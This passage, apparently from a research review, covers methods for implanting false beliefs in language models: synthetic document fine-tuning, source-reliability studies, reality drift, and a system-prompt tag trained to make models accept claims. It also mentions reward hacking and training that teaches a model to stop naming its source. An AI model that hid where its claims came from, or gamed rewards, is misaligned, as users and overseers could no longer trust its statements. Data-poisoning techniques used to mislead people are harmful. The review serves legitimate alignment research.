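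This is a severe failure, but fine-tuning may not be the only cause. The transformer was small and could have memorized each person's occupation without learning that occupation depends on education. If so, it had learned no connection through which a change to one could affect the other.

### Synthetic documents and depth of belief

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on a claim using thousands of documents instead of a single sentence. A language model first describes in detail a world in which the claim is true, then writes news articles, textbook passages and papers that treat it as true. Developers then train the target model to predict these documents, as in pretraining.

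Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested SDF on 24 false claims, mostly with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. For each claim they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They compared SDF with a persuasive system prompt and with AlphaEdit, a method that directly overwrites associations in the weights. They measured belief depth in three ways:

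- Generality: whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness: whether the claim survives an instruction to answer from first principles, a request to find errors in a text that assumes it, and a four-turn debate with another model.
- Representation: whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classify the claim as true.

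AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Prompted and SDF models both used the claims in related tasks, but prompted models often gave them up under pressure, while SDF models mostly defended them. Longer reasoning made little difference to the SDF models. One Qwen model wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still answered 450°F.

On most claims, the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, whether the claim was implanted by prompting or SDF. Since the prompted models often abandoned those claims, passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting belief. Slocum and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, in which they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to separate the false claims from the true ones. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's training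 data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Identifying a claim as false doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents also had quirks that the probes could have detected, such as an unusual number of words expressing surprise.

### Plausibility and repetition

SDF worked least well on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer on multiple-choice questions predicted success well, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. The model's rating of each claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor. Additional documents helped most with the least plausible claims.

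Conditioning would produce this pattern, but improbable claims are also harder to instill through ordinary gradient training, as in the earlier example of the pigment reports. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether the same amount of evidence multiplies the odds of every claim by the same factor, which success rates on 24 claims can't show.

The results on repetition fit conditioning much less well. When Slocum and colleagues tightly restricted how much the weights could change, one pass over the 40,000 documents implanted claims weakly, but ten passes implanted them strongly. With the usual settings and a fixed number of training steps, repeating far fewer documents many times worked about as well for the more plausible claims.

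Later passes over a document probably have an effect partly because a single pass doesn't extract everything from it. But further copies would keep pushing the model in the same direction even after it had extracted everything. For implausible claims, new documents did have somewhat more effect than repeated ones. For one such claim, the belief rate was 80% with 40,000 different documents and 50% with 2,000 documents repeated for the same number of steps.

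### Whether models discount poor sources

Slocum and colleagues also rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none, but this made no real difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, though it also made the documents more generic. Belief depended much more on whether the documents agreed with the description of the invented world and stated the claim directly. Even obvious signs of fabrication, such as a "[Name Here]" placeholder, mattered less than these two factors.

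The experiment doesn't quite show that these models ignore who is speaking, which would be a failure to condition properly. None of the rewritten versions attributed the claim to a source with a record of being wrong. The number of documents could also hide a difference between good and mediocre sources. If each of 40,000 independent reports multiplied the odds by only 1.01, together they would multiply them by e^398, so a Bayesian would end up practically certain with either kind of source. A better test would use a few dozen reports, some from a known hoaxer.

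In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that an invented name, such as "xyz", stood for a famous person, such as Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which served as its source. The training data also included questions and answers about the invented names. These always agreed with the statements marked by one string and always contradicted those marked by the other, so the model could learn which source was reliable.

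In a second stage, the model trained on new statements, each with one of the two strings, and no questions. It then answered questions about the new names better if their statements had carried the reliable string, even though its training loss was almost the same for both kinds of statement. This difference disappeared when the strings were uninformative in the first stage.

The effect was small in the main test. When asked directly whom a name stood for, the model did better on names introduced by a string it had never seen than on names introduced by the reliable string, which is odd because a source with no record shouldn't be more persuasive than one with a perfect record. The model may not be estimating reliability at all. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage of training left the weights at a point where a gradient step on a reliable-looking statement also improves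 the answers to related questions. They found some evidence for this in the gradients, and in the main setup a linear probe on the activations failed to identify which string had introduced a name.

The two studies are compatible. A model can learn to rely less on a source that its training data repeatedly contradict, even though famous names have little effect when the documents all agree. Neither study shows that models discount sources by the right amount.

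### Changes in related and unrelated beliefs

SDF spreads a claim to related questions much better than the single-fact edits did, but how well it does so depends on what the documents cover. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of one description instead of varied documents, the models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. A Bayesian who accepted the claim would change related beliefs without needing documents that spell out the consequences.

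*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as helpful to developers and compatible with good behaviour. A model that fully accepted this should no longer treat its own reward hacking as evidence of bad character. But the documents did not prevent the emergent misalignment that follows from training on reward hacking.

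Fine-tuning can also change beliefs when it shouldn't. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call one such side effect reality drift. They gave models text such as "Is Tyrell Corporation real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as endings. SDF on documents about an AI system's hidden habits raised Qwen3-14B's probability of "real" from 3% to 53% for Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, and from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter. The documents presented invented organizations as real, which might make a careful reader more willing to believe in unfamiliar names but doesn't explain the change for Harry Potter.

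The timing of the training also matters. Nutter and colleagues trained the base model on the documents, then added the resulting weight changes to the post-trained model. They compared this with ordinary SDF on five false facts, at about the same strength of belief (82% and 84%). The gap between the probabilities for real and made-up entities was 87 points in the original model, 81 with their method and 60 with ordinary SDF.

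In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on the documents before post-training, which they ran themselves. The probability that made-up entities were real ended only 5 points above that of a control model, although belief in the target entities was as strong as with ordinary SDF. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier documents were mixed with ordinary text, but a Bayesian would reach the same posterior whichever evidence came first.

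### Beliefs that a tag can switch on

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any claim placed in a special tag in its system prompt. Each training document followed a tag containing a claim that the document presupposed. They then put new claims in the tag and measured the belief rate, the share of responses in which the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source.

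On simple questions, the belief rate for new claims generated by the same program as the training claims rose from 0.09 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. On claims from two public datasets, the rate was lower but also rose, from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to about 0.6 after 4,000.

The results depended on the strength of the model's prior, though not in the way conditioning would suggest. When asked about consequences or for rough estimates, the model used false claims about science and past events nearly as often as models given SDF on each claim separately. It did worse on events after its training data ended, even though it had no contrary belief to overcome, because it tended to say that the information came from the prompt. This is a reasonable response to something it has just been told, but the belief rate counts it as a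 failure, so a low rate doesn't always mean low confidence.

The beliefs were weaker under challenge than those from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). In one test with 80 claims, a user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted the claim. The fine-tuned model still asserted the claim at the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief in the activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make the model more likely to produce. At each token, they counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. The trained model averaged 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true ones.

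These figures suggest that the model doesn't internally represent the claim as false while affirming it in its output. But training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the lens may partly be detecting a general loss of such words. In the trained model, the count also didn't predict which claims the model would maintain after the user objected.

If these are credences, they can't belong to the weights alone, since the same weights produce opposite answers about the founding of Apple in two conversations with different tags. They could still be credences that depend on context, just as the beliefs of someone who trusts an almanac depend on what it says. But that person would trust the almanac less after finding many errors in it. Many of the claims in the training tags contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining, yet training made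 it more willing to accept further tagged claims.

The tag is easier to understand as a heading, like the one for the forum in the Moon example. In training, the documents after a tag always treated its claim as true, so a good predictor of text should continue as if the claim were true, whatever the facts are. The lens showed no sign of a separate opinion that the tag left unchanged, but it relied on a list of words for falsehood, which could easily miss such an opinion. Scale may also matter. In a 27-billion-parameter model, about 90% of responses acted on the tagged claim, but no more than 20% did so without citing the prompt, which looks more like following an instruction than believing a claim.

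Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the 8-billion-parameter model for acting on the claim and never naming the tag as its source, even in its written reasoning. After this training, the model matched ordinary SDF on some tests. They warn that the reward is almost the same as their measure of belief, so the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim more firmly. The share of claims that survived the user's objections, which the reward didn't target, rose only from 47% to 55%.
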